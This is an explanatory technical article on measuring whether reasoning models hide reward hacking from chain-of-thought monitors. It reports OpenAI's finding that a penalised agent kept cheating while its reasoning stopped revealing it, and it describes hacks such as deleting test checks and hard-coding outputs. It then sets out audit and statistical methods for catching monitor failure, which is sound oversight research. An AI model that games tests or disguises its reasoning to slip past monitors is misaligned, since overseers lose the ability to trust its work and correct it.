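# Falling monitor recall with continued reward hacking as a sign of hidden reasoning

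## The 2025 OpenAI result and the quantities it compares

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by having it attempt a task many times. A program or another model scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more common. Companies use this method to produce reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they base the score, or reward, on something close to it, such as whether code passes its tests. A model can then get the reward by switching off the tests instead of repairing the code. This is a reward hack, an output that gets reward through a flaw in the task's scoring rather than by doing the task.

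A chain of thought is ordinary text, so a second model, called a monitor, can read it and flag attempts that look like cheating. Depending on the set-up, the monitor reads the chain of thought, the actions (file edits, commands) or both. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists such monitoring among the company's safeguards, along with safety training, behavioural testing and code review.

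There is some reason to expect a model's plan to cheat to show up in its chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reinforcement learning in effect searches for the chains of thought that best help a model reach a high-reward answer, and it normally doesn't punish anything the model writes there. Working out in plain words how to disable a test therefore helps the model disable it and carries no penalty. A monitor penalty changes this by cutting the training reward when the monitor flags an attempt. In March 2025 OpenAI reported what happened when it applied such a penalty.

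### The experiment

The result comes from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a post by Bowen Baker and five colleagues. In the coding tasks it describes, an agent received a partly written code repository and was told to make all the unit tests pass, which are short programs that each check one piece of the code. The agent then alternated between chain-of-thought messages and actions such as viewing or editing files.

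At first, OpenAI used a monitor only to observe an agent, a reasoning model in the class of its o1 and o3-mini. The monitor was GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, with a simple prompt, and it read the agent's chain of thought, intermediate actions and final outputs. During training, the agent found two hacks that worked in nearly all of its environments, and the hacking rate spiked twice. Each time, staff noticed the hack and patched the bugs behind it, and the rate dropped. OpenAI found this monitor far more effective than one that saw only the agent's actions.

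If a monitor catches hacks that well, a developer will naturally consider training against it. OpenAI tested this by comparing two agents. The baseline agent trained as usual, while the penalised agent received a lower reward whenever it triggered the monitor. Three plots show, over the course of training, the fraction of each agent's attempts that were good solutions without cheating, the fraction in which the monitor caught cheating, and the fraction in which the agent cheated and the monitor missed it.

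The penalised agent completed more tasks without cheating than the baseline did, and it cheated less often. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of that cheating. OpenAI interpreted this as a sign that the agent had learned to hide its intent, and recommended that developers of frontier models not apply strong optimisation pressure to chains of thought. It did not rule out light pressure, which can produce more capable and better-behaved models, but it urged extreme caution because developers will find it hard to measure when the hiding begins.

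Two transcripts illustrate the change. In the baseline transcript, the agent writes that it can skip all the tests by defining a certain function in the test framework's configuration file, writes out that function, and then adds it. In the penalised agent's transcript, the chain of thought is a loose discussion of possible causes of a bug in a counter. The agent's patch then replaces the test's check on the counter with an empty statement, so that the test passes trivially. The last line of the chain of thought does mention adapting the test to the program's behaviour as an alternative to a real fix, but a reader would still struggle to predict the hack from the reasoning. The two transcripts also seem to concern different repositories, so they illustrate each style of reasoning but do not compare the two kinds of training on the same task.

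OpenAI gives no numbers for the three curves in the text of its post, so "almost all" cannot be converted to a percentage. The company also does not explain how it identified the cheating that its monitor missed. Someone or something other than the monitor had to decide that those attempts were cheating, and every error in that decision affects the curve on which the finding depends. The text does not mention a repeat of either training run.

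OpenAI acknowledges that its result is limited because the penalising monitor saw only the chain of thought and not the actions. The researchers chose this setup to study supervision of the chain of thought in isolation, and they add that hacks like the deleted check were possible only because of it. A monitor that could read the code patch would have had the evidence. So when OpenAI calls the remaining cheating undetectable, it means undetectable by this monitor, which was deliberately not shown the actions.

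### Definitions

Five rates suffice to state the result exactly.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| h | true hack rate | the share of all attempts that are reward hacks, on evidence independent of the monitor |
| r | monitor recall | the share of true hacks that the monitor flags |
| f | false-positive rate | the share of honest attempts that the monitor flags |
| q | flag rate | the share of all attempts that the monitor flags, hacks and honest attempts together |
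| u | undetected hack rate | the share of all attempts that are hacks the monitor misses, equal to h(1 − r) |

An honest attempt is any attempt that is not a hack, and that includes honest failures.

In OpenAI's plots, the curve for cheating that the monitor caught is h × r, and the curve for cheating it missed is u. Adding the two gives h, and dividing the first by that sum gives r. None of the three curves shows f. The penalised agent's h was lower than the baseline's but above zero, and its r was close to zero.

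OpenAI attributes the low r to obfuscation, a learned change in the chain of thought that leaves out or disguises the reasoning behind a behaviour that continues. The behaviour must continue, because if it stops, a cleaner chain of thought is what a developer would hope for. A low r does not by itself prove obfuscation under a penalty, because *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that monitors also missed hacks after training on a flawed reward.

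A planted-loophole task contains a flaw that its designers put there on purpose, so that a program can check whether the model exploited it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from one point in training. Running planted-loophole tasks on a series of checkpoints is one way to track h and r over time.

### Why the flag rate alone misleads

Of the five rates, only q can be calculated from the monitor's output alone. The others require knowing which attempts were really hacks. Developers may therefore track only q and mistake a fall after the penalty starts for proof that the penalty is working.

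The trouble is that q mixes three unknowns. Take N attempts. Of these, hN are hacks, and the monitor flags a share r of them, which makes hrN flags. The other (1 − h)N attempts are honest, and the monitor flags a share f of those, which makes (1 − h)fN more. Add the two and divide by N:

q = hr + (1 − h)f

A fall in q can thus come from a fall in h, which is what the developer wants, or from a fall in r, which is what the developer fears. (It can also come from a fall in f, if the monitor raises fewer false alarms.)

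The two cases can produce the same flag rate, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that before the penalty the model hacks on 40% of attempts, and the monitor catches 90% of the hacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts. The flag rate is then 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.02, or 37.2%. After some training under the penalty, it drops to about 3.8%. This could be because the penalty worked, reducing the hack rate h to 2% while the monitor stayed as good as before. But the flag rate would also be 3.8% if h had fallen only to 30% and recall had fallen to about 7.9%, with the monitor still wrongly flagging 2% of honest attempts.

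| | h | r | f | q | u | Share of flags that are real hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 40% | 90% | 2% | 37.2% | 4.0% | 97% |
| Real suppression | 2% | 90% | 2% | 3.8% | 0.2% | 48% |
| Obfuscation | 30% | 7.9% | 2% | 3.8% | 27.6% | 63% |

The dashboard shows 3.8% in both cases, but undetected hacks make up 0.2% of attempts with real suppression and 27.6% with obfuscation. The obfuscation figure is nearly 140 times as high, and far above the 4% before anyone intervened.

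Nor are these two the only candidates. Rearranging the identity gives r = f + (q − f)/h, so with q at 3.8% and f at 2% every true hack rate from about 1.8% up to 100% has some recall that fits. Substituting this into the definition of u gives

u = h(1 − f) − (q − f)

With q and f fixed, each extra percentage point of hacking raises undetected hacking by 0.98 percentage points.

Reading the flagged attempts by hand does not help much either. As the last column of the table shows, 48% of the flags are real hacks in the suppressed run and 63% in the obfuscated one, so if anything the monitor looks more reliable in the run where it has failed. A review of flags cannot find the hacks that the monitor did not flag.

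Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and they have a standard correction for it. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the identity for a disease in place of a hack. Their sensitivity is r, their specificity is 1 − f, and solving for the true rate gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

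h = (q − f)/(r − f)

In a worked example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, a raw rate of 5.3%. Correcting for the test's known errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, though with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

A training team can't rely on the same method, measuring r and f once at the start and correcting q from then on. As Edwards and colleagues stress, the sensitivity and specificity must carry over from the validation data to the main study. Unlike a virus, a model trained under a monitor penalty changes in response to the test results, and the penalty rewards exactly those changes that make the starting value of r obsolete. In the illustration, a team that uses the old recall of 90% estimates a hack rate of 2% in both worlds, although the true rate in the obfuscated one is 30%. The formula is still valid, but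 it needs a current value of r, which nobody can get without labelled hacks from the current model.

A little more arithmetic suggests why hacking might decline under a penalty without disappearing, the pattern in OpenAI's plots. Assume that a hack always passes the tests and earns 1, that an honest attempt passes with probability p, and that each flag costs c. The average reward is 1 − cr for a hack and p − cf for an honest attempt, so honesty pays better only when

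c(r − f) > 1 − p

With c = 1 and the illustration's starting rates, honest work has a higher expected reward than hacking on any task that the model can solve honestly more than 12% of the time. When recall falls to 7.9%, that threshold rises to 94%. This toy model ignores how hard each habit is to learn, but it shows that the penalty's effect and the correction formula both depend on the difference r − f. As that difference shrinks, the penalty discourages hacking less and the flag rate carries less information about it.

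In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured a case where the difference was about zero. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on short Python problems, rewarding it for passing the visible tests and applying pressure from a monitor that read only the chain of thought. They then gave it four attempts at each of 192 problems from outside its training set, and counted a program as a hack if it passed the visible tests but failed the full set. Of the 768 attempts, 663 were hacks. The monitor flagged 9 of the hacks and 3 of the other 105 attempts.

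That makes h 86.3%, r 1.4% and f 2.9%. The flag rate is 12 in 768, or 1.6%, and undetected hacks make up 85% of all attempts. A model that never hacked would produce the same flag rate if the monitor raised false alarms on 1.6% of its attempts. With so few flags, the difference between 1.4% and 2.9% may well be due to chance, and a flag from this monitor is almost no evidence of whether an attempt is a hack. Anwar and colleagues chose this checkpoint from three training runs because it hacked the most. It therefore shows how large the gap between flag rate and hack rate can be, but not how often such gaps occur.

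Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, came closer to the two worlds of the illustration, because the same training recipe produced both the good and the bad outcome. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model, on Python problems with one visible test each. The usual hack was a program that returns the answer the visible test expects. Their monitor measured how early the model committed to an answer, rather than looking for suspicious text. It cut the chain of thought short, had the model answer from the fragment, and checked whether that answer matched its final one. The theory was that a model can settle on such a hack from the first line. During training, the model received less reward when it committed early.

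Zhou and Tao ran two versions of this monitor with three random seeds each. At the end of training, the median score was zero, the minimum, in all six runs. The model hacked on between 9% and 16% of attempts in three runs and between 88% and 94% in the other three. Both outcomes occurred under each version of the monitor, where only the seed differed between runs. The average score was no better a guide than the median. Under the version with a single cut, the run with the most hacking had the lowest average. In one heavily hacking run, all 128 sampled attempts opened with the same stock sentence about reading the test cases carefully. Such padding pushed the answer past the point that the monitor checked, and the hack still came afterwards.

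The parallel with OpenAI's experiment is loose. A commitment score differs from a monitor's flag, and Zhou and Tao concede that their penalty made a near-zero score easy to reach because it only ever pushed towards later commitment. Even the better runs contained hacks. But the seed effect is harder to dismiss, because in the version with a single cut, the random seed alone made the difference between 9% and 93% hacking under the same recipe. OpenAI describes only one baseline agent and one penalised agent, so if seeds can matter this much, comparing the two cannot show how much of the difference was due to the penalty.

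## Measuring the hack rate and the monitor's recall

To measure the current hack rate h and recall r, a team first has to establish which attempts were hacks without relying on the monitor. It can then audit both flagged and unflagged attempts to estimate recall, check whether it has found enough hacks to detect a fall in recall, and correct the estimates for labeling errors.

### Labelling hacks without the monitor

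Labels should be based on changed files, commands and test results, which are safer evidence than a chain of thought that may disguise the hack. If the labeller reads the same reasoning as the monitor, both miss a well-disguised hack. The hack is then counted as an honest attempt, which lowers the measured hack rate h and makes the monitor's recall r look higher than it is.

The team must also decide how to treat cheating that fails. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and checked each attempt against two labels. The first applies if the final code or tests contain a shortcut, such as a hard-coded output or a rewritten test. The second applies only if the shortcut also worked, meaning the attempt passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. An attempt that deletes one failing test but fails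 another visible test gets only the first label.

A failed shortcut isn't a reward hack as defined here, because it didn't get the reward. But if the team labels it honest, a monitor that correctly flags it will appear to raise a false alarm, which increases f. The team can avoid this by giving failed shortcuts a third label and excluding them from both r and f. *SimHack* (2026) instead counts attempted hacks as hacks, along with shortcuts attached to code that works anyway. Either rule works if the team applies it to every checkpoint.

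For code, held-out tests are an easy source of labels, and Anwar and colleagues used them. *SpecBench* (2026) measures hacking by the gap between the pass rates on visible and held-out tests. This gap between averages does not identify which attempts were hacks, so it cannot be used to calculate recall.

Labelling each attempt by its test results solves that, but it produces both false positives and false negatives. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) held back 30% of the tests (at most ten) on hard programming problems and compared the results with human review. Some honest programs failed a held-out test because they were slow or missed an edge case. Some of Claude Sonnet 4's hard-coded answers failed even the visible tests, so checking only the programs that passed those tests would have missed them. In three other cases, the same model used a shortcut that passed every test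 because the tests covered the problem poorly. Jiang and colleagues also found 150 attempts that contained a shortcut and still passed the hidden tests.

A program can also compare the test files before and after an attempt. Where Qwen3-8B could edit the tests, 98.2% of its shortcuts changed them, so this check would have found nearly all of those. It would find a far smaller share in some other settings. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used a language model to sort successful cheats on multi-file software tasks into four methods: editing the tests, making a value compare as equal to anything, returning different results on successive calls, and recognising the test's inputs and treating them specially. Only the first method changes the test files. On one set of tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in over 79% of their cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 used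 each of the four methods more than 14% of the time. If training moved a model from editing the tests to another method, the check would show a falling hack rate even though the model was still hacking. The check also produces false positives. In *EvilGenie*, Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted the test script in six runs whose solutions were correct, apparently to clean up.

Tasks with planted loopholes remove much of the guesswork from identifying hacks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) builds such tasks from text-based games, and a follow-up, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), applies the idea to 89 command-line tasks. Each command-line task contains a folder with the reference solution and the tests, plus a note that nobody should explore it, and a file watcher logs every access. *ImpossibleBench* alters unit tests until they contradict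 the written specification and tells the agent to follow the specification, so any pass implies a shortcut. Designers have to test such traps too. A language model wrote the alterations, and on the multi-file tasks Zhong and colleagues discarded 8.8% of one kind and 3.4% of the other because the original fix, or no fix at all, could pass the altered tests.

When a watcher in the command-line tasks records a hit, the agent did access the file, but it hacked in the sense used here only if it also used what it found. When the watcher records nothing, the agent may still have cheated by a route that nobody planted. Roth and colleagues therefore call the benchmark "sound but not complete" and treat their rates as lower bounds.

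The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. The same paper compared four models on three benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 hacked the most often of the four on the command-line tasks but the least often on *ImpossibleBench*. All four hacked at least 78% of the *ImpossibleBench* tasks and at most 2% of the *EvilGenie* tasks. The prompt matters as well. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accessed the planted files in 34.5% of tasks when the prompt contained no warning, in 15.9% when it contained a general instruction to avoid vulnerabilities, and in none when it forbade access to solutions and tests. A team that tracks h across checkpoints should therefore keep the tasks and prompts fixed. It should also plant more than one kind of loophole, because a model may exploit only some kinds. In the earlier set of games, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution file but exploited a planted bug in 28% of trials.

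Human reviewers can recognise hacks that nobody planted, but their time is expensive, so teams are tempted to show them only the attempts that a cheaper check has already flagged. Gabor and colleagues did this, spot-checked the rest, and therefore describe their hack rates as lower bounds. A screen can miss many hacks. When Jiang and colleagues labelled attempts beyond those an initial screen had selected, they found 8,413 more shortcuts, about a quarter of the 34,273 in the final data.

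Their labeller was GPT-5.4, a language model, which saw the files and test results. This is far cheaper than human review, but a model that labels hacks is in effect a second monitor and may miss the same hacks as the first. In one *ImpossibleBench* transcript, the agent defended code that contradicted its task as necessary for "backward compatibility", and the monitor, Claude Opus 4, accepted the excuse.

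One workable approach is to run every automatic check on every attempt, then have a human review every attempt that any check flags, plus a random sample of the rest. The reviewer should not know the monitor's verdict. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, gives its two language-model judges evidence that a human reviewer also needs: a record of what the agent read and wrote, the final code, and scores recomputed on data the agent never saw.

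### Auditing flagged and unflagged attempts

Reviewing only the flagged attempts measures the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, but not its recall. Medical researchers call the error from estimating recall this way verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a test's sensitivity, the medical term for recall, comes out too high if only patients who test positive get the definitive examination. The estimate is then 100%, because any patients the test missed are never examined.

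The usual remedy is to examine some of the negatives and scale up. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the standard version, by Begg and Greenes, which uses the proportions among the verified cases to estimate the numbers among the rest. As a made-up example, suppose a monitor flags 400 of 10,000 attempts. Reviewers check every flag and confirm 90%. They also check a random 500 of the 9,600 unflagged attempts and find 10 hacks.

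| | Attempts | Checked | Hacks found | Estimated hacks in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 400 | 360 | 360 |
| Unflagged | 9,600 | 500 | 10 | 192 |

Ten in 500 is 2%, which implies about 192 missed hacks among the 9,600. Estimated recall is therefore 360 out of 552, or about 65%. The same audit gives h = 5.5%, u = 1.9% and f = 0.4%. A team that checked only the flags would find nine in ten correct, without learning that the monitor was missing about a third of the hacks.

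Ten hacks are too few for a precise estimate, though. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval for 10 in 500 runs from about 1.0% to 3.6%, which implies between 92 and 350 missed hacks and a recall between 51% and 80%. This range accounts only for uncertainty in the unflagged audit, and it would be wider if reviewers had checked only some of the flags. An audit that found 40 hacks in 2,000 would narrow the recall range to between 58% and 72%.

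An audit that finds no hacks in a sample of 500 is still compatible with a hack rate of up to 0.6%, by the rule of three, which divides 3 by the sample size. That would mean 58 missed hacks and a recall of 86%. Medical statisticians have the same difficulty. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports simulations in which the standard corrections were unreliable when there were few false negatives. Advanced obfuscation is much easier to see in an audit. In the checkpoint that Anwar and colleagues examined, 654 of the 756 unflagged attempts were hacks, so a reviewer who opened ten at random would almost certainly have noticed the problem.

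Reviewers can estimate the number of missed hacks more precisely, without reviewing more attempts, by sampling more heavily where hacks are more likely. Suppose that simple checks mark 600 of the 9,600 unflagged attempts as suspicious, and that 180 of these are hacks, compared with only 12 of the other 9,000. If reviewers sample 250 attempts from each group and scale up each result separately, the standard error of the estimate is about 27, compared with about 60 if they sample 500 at random from all 9,600. They must still sample the unsuspicious group because it will contain any hacks that the checks weren't built to find.

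For a monitor that outputs a score, recall also depends on where the team sets the threshold. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared several monitors by setting each one's threshold so that it flagged 2% of the ordinary solutions the models produced before they learned to hack. This keeps f comparable across monitors, provided that the ordinary solutions are honest. Zhong and colleagues read some of the attempts their monitors had flagged on unaltered benchmarks and found that most involved cheating, so they treat the flag rate on those benchmarks as only an upper limit on f.

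Recall also varies by task. On *ImpossibleBench*, language-model monitors caught 86–89% of cheats on single-file problems but only 42–65% on multi-file ones. A shift in which tasks are hacked can therefore lower overall recall and cause a false alarm. For example, if a monitor catches 90% of hacks on simple tasks and 50% on complex ones, and 80% of the hacks occur on simple tasks, its overall recall is 82%. If the hacking then shifts until 70% of it occurs on complex tasks, overall recall drops to 62%, even though recall on each type of task is unchanged.

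*It's Just a Small Weapon* reports that, on multi-file tasks, monitors caught a different share of hacks by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, than of hacks by models trained to have a particular character. The shares were about the same when the comparison covered only the 70 tasks that every model had hacked. A team should report recall separately for each type of task, or give the types the same weights at every checkpoint.

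Finally, the team has to be clear about which output counts as a flag. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared a language-model judge on a deployed food-ordering agent with exhaustive human review. In one batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the gate that passes or fails each conversation caught none of them. The samples are small. In another batch, the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, which is compatible with a recall anywhere from 6% to 55%. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed none of those because nobody had connected it to the judge's assessments. In a training run, r should refer to the flag that reduces the reward or alerts staff. The team should still keep the judge's notes, since they can show whether a fall in recall comes from the monitor or from a broken connection.

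### How many hacks a recall estimate needs

The uncertainty in a recall estimate depends mainly on how many confirmed hacks lie behind it. For a team that knows its baseline recall and wants to notice a fall, the standard approximation for the number of hacks is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the baseline recall and p₁ is the lower recall that the team wants to detect. The factor 1.645 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. To detect a fall from 90% to 80%, the team needs about 69 hacks. These have to come from attempts sampled without regard to the monitor's verdict, so if h is 2%, the team must fully check about 3,450 attempts.

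| Recall falls from 90% to | Confirmed hacks needed | Attempts to check, h = 40% | Attempts to check, h = 10% | Attempts to check, h = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 253 | 633 | 2,530 | 12,650 |
| 80% | 69 | 173 | 690 | 3,450 |
| 70% | 20 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |

The number of episodes that must be checked rises steeply as the fall in recall gets smaller, which makes obfuscation hard to catch early. It also rises as the penalty reduces the hack rate, h. A collapse as large as the one OpenAI reported can be detected with only a few confirmed hacks. If recall were still 90%, the monitor would have a one in a thousand chance of missing three confirmed hacks in a row.

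Planted-loophole tasks help here because a program checks for hacks, and hacks are usually more common. At the 15.9% rate that GPT-5.6 Sol showed under a general warning, collecting 69 hacks would take about 434 attempts, with no human review. However, the measured recall applies to the planted hacks, and a monitor may do better or worse on others.

The figure of 69 is optimistic for two reasons. It assumes that the 90% baseline is known exactly. If the team has to estimate recall at both checkpoints, it needs about 157 hacks at each. The figure also assumes that hacks are independent, but training can include many attempts at the same task, and these tend to be similar. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) sampled 16 attempts for each prompt at every training step. A monitor that misses one hack on a task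 will probably miss similar ones.

Survey statisticians allow for correlation within groups by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation. With five hacks per task and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2, so the number of hacks needed rises from 69 to 152. To calculate the interval, Jiang and colleagues resampled whole problems 2,000 times and recalculated the result each time. Resampling whole tasks in the same way avoids the need to estimate ρ. None of these numbers allows for the extra false alarms from testing at many checkpoints.

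### Correcting for label errors

Labelling mistakes matter more as hacks become rarer. Jiang and colleagues had people check 305 of their labels with help from a language model, and the checkers agreed with 97.0% of them. That is good for a dataset in which a fifth of the attempts contain a shortcut. But if h were 1%, a labeller that wrongly marked 3% of honest attempts as hacks would produce about three false hacks for every real one.

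Let e be the share of honest attempts that the labeller wrongly marks as hacks. Assume for now that it finds every real hack, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. The recall that the team measures is then

apparent recall = [hr + (1 − h)ef] / [h + (1 − h)e]

Measured recall is the share of attempts that both the labeller and the monitor mark, divided by the share that the labeller marks. For example, a monitor might have a constant recall of 90% and a constant false-positive rate of 2%, while the labeller has an e of 1%.

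| True h | Hack rate according to the labels | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.6% | 89% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 83% |
| 2% | 3.0% | 61% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 46% |

The monitor is the same in every row. Its measured recall falls because honest attempts make up a growing share of the attempts counted as hacks, and the monitor correctly doesn't flag them. A penalty that worked well could therefore look like a failure, because the measured hack rate would never reach zero and measured recall would nearly halve.

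The coding task in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* shows how high e can be. It labels a program a hack if it passes some but not all of the ten tests, which an honest program with a bug can easily do. Control models trained on the correct reward still had measured hack rates of 11% to 15%. If e were 11% in the illustration, apparent recall would be 9% at a true h of 1%.

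The paper uses the control models to adjust for this. It calculates the fraction of labelled hacks that the flawed reward accounts for, then divides the measured recall by that fraction, capping the result at 100%. For gpt-oss-20b, the labelled hack rate was 67% after training on the flawed reward and 15% for the control, so the fraction is (67 − 15)/67, or 78%. In the last row of the table, the same method adjusts 46% to about 93%, close to the true 90%. The method requires a comparable model that doesn't hack, such as one trained on the same tasks with the loophole closed.

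A team that knows its labeller's error rates can correct h directly with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The labeller now takes the place of the monitor. If it marks a share a of all attempts and a share s of real hacks, then

h = (a − e) / (s − e)

In the last row of the table, a is 1.99%, s is 100% and e is 1%, which gives back the true h of 1%. Recall follows from the share b of attempts that the labeller and the monitor both mark:

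r = [b − (1 − h)ef] / (hs)

With b at 0.92%, this gives the correct value, 90%. The second formula still assumes that the two make unrelated mistakes. If they miss the same hacks, the corrected recall will be too high.

To estimate s and e, the team compares the labeller with careful human review on a calibration set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) made this comparison for an AI classifier that judged whether two items from different reviewers were similar. The classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, so s was 87% and e was 3.2%. If a hack labeller with the same error rates marked 10% of attempts as hacks, the corrected h would be 8.1%. If it marked 4%, the corrected h would be 1.0%.

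If it marked 3%, the result would be slightly negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* replaces such values with zero, but the team should keep the original value as a warning that e may have changed. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing* notes that a negative result does not fit the assumed error rates.

The corrected h is also less certain than it looks, because a, s and e are all estimates. If they come from independent samples, the variance is approximately

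Var(h) ≈ [Var(a) + h² × Var(s) + (1 − h)² × Var(e)] / (s − e)²

When h is small, the term for e matters far more than the term for s. With h at 2% and only 94 honest examples to estimate e, that term alone gives the corrected h a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, which is larger than h. A thousand honest examples would reduce it to about 0.65 points. At low hack rates, most of the calibration effort should therefore go into honest attempts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers an adaptive method for dividing the labels between honest attempts and hacks.

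According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, s − e, is small, so it cannot compensate for a weak labeller. The interval in Rogan and Gladen's original paper relies on a normal approximation and, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, performs poorly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* instead draws new samples of papers and new values of s and e 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the corrected results as the interval. A training team can do the same with tasks in place of papers.

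The labeller's error rates, like the monitor's, can change during training, so the team has to repeat the calibration. Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked as a penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems where it could overwrite the tests, and penalised outputs that a language-model judge flagged. The model added an explanation after the code in 5% of its hacks when trained without the judge and in 29% when trained with it, and the judge was slightly more likely to miss hacks with such explanations. The model wrote no chain of thought, so this is not evidence about hidden reasoning, but a language model that labels hacks could lose accuracy in the same way.

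If frequent recalibration is impractical, a team can base h on a small set of human labels from the current checkpoint and use the automatic labeller only to reduce noise in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes one such method, PPI++. It starts with the hack rate in the human-labelled sample and adds λ times the difference between the automatic labeller's rate on all attempts and its rate on that sample, where λ is chosen to keep the variance low. Suppose that people find hacks in 2.4% of 500 random attempts, while the automatic labeller marks 5.0% of those 500 and 4.4% of the full set. The sample seems to contain slightly more hacks than average, so with λ at 0.8 the estimate drops to 1.9%. The calculation doesn't use the labeller's error rates, so it doesn't matter if they have changed since the last checkpoint.

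### What to log at every checkpoint

*SimHack* stores the text, label and reward of its attempts at every training step. A team that wants to measure recall needs somewhat more. For each attempt in the sample, it should record:

- the checkpoint, training seed, task, task type and version of the prompt
- the full chain of thought, commands, final files and reward, so that someone can relabel the attempt later
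- the result of each labelling method separately, with failed cheating under its own label
- the monitor's version, raw score, threshold and written verdict, and whether the flag changed the reward
- whether a person reviewed the attempt, and how likely the sampling scheme was to select it

The selection probability is easy to forget, and without it nobody can scale an uneven audit back up to the whole run.

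For the checkpoint as a whole, the log should contain:

- the number of flagged and unflagged attempts, how many of each the reviewers checked, and how many hacks they found
- h, r, f, q and u with their intervals, both overall and for each type of task
- the labeller's uncorrected hack rate, its current s and e, and the number of calibration examples behind each

Counts are more useful than percentages alone. A recall of 80% could mean that the monitor caught 4 of 5 hacks or 400 of 500, and only the second is good evidence that recall has fallen from 90%.

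## Deciding whether a gap means hidden reasoning

When an audit shows that recall has fallen while hacking continues, the monitor's flags no longer track the behaviour, so a low flag rate can't be trusted. But the gap alone doesn't show that the model has learned to hide its reasons. Recall can also fall if the penalty removed only the hacks that the model described openly, the model found a hack that the monitor doesn't detect, reasoning became shorter on every task, or someone changed the monitor.

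### Removing only the openly stated hacks

A monitor penalty lowers the reward only for hacks that the monitor catches, so it discourages easily caught hacks the most. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 32% of attempts are overt hacks, in which the chain of thought states the plan, and 8% are quiet hacks, in which the chain of thought barely mentions it. If the monitor catches 95% of the overt hacks and 30% of the quiet ones, it flags 32.8 of the 40 hacks in every 100 attempts, a recall of 82%. Undetected hacks make up the other 7.2% of attempts.

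Now suppose that training removes every overt hack and leaves the quiet ones unchanged. Recall drops to 30%, even though the reasoning behind the remaining hacks is the same as before and the model hides nothing new. Undetected hacks fall to 5.6% of attempts, because the few overt hacks that the monitor used to miss are also gone.

| | Overt hacks | Quiet hacks | h | r | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
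| Before the penalty | 32% | 8% | 40% | 82% | 7.2% |
| All overt hacks stop | 0% | 8% | 8% | 30% | 5.6% |
| A few overt hacks turn quiet, the rest stop | 0% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 7.0% |
| Half of the overt hacks turn quiet, the rest stop | 0% | 24% | 24% | 30% | 16.8% |

Recall is 30% in each of the last three rows, so measuring it more precisely would not tell them apart. The undetected hack rate u is more useful because it includes missed hacks of every kind, so removing hacks cannot raise it. If u rises, some kind of hack has become more common or harder to catch.

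The reverse does not hold. When a few overt hacks turn quiet, quiet hacks grow by a quarter, but u ends at 7.0%, slightly below its starting value. In this example, quiet hacks would have to pass about 10.3% of attempts before u exceeded that value. The rate of quiet hacks is a more sensitive measure, and it stays at 8% if the penalty only removes overt hacks. To measure this rate, a team labels hacks from files and test results as before, and only then reads the chains of thought of the labelled hacks to see which state the plan.

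Quiet hacks can become more common without the model learning a new way to evade detection, because training can multiply hacks that already escape the penalty. Wong and colleagues tested for this in runs that penalised the model when a probe fired. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. They ran the trained model's outputs back through the original model and compared the probe's scores on the two sets of activations. If the probe misses a hack on both sets, the model is exploiting an error that the probe had from the start. If it misses the hack only on the trained model's activations, training has changed the model's internals.

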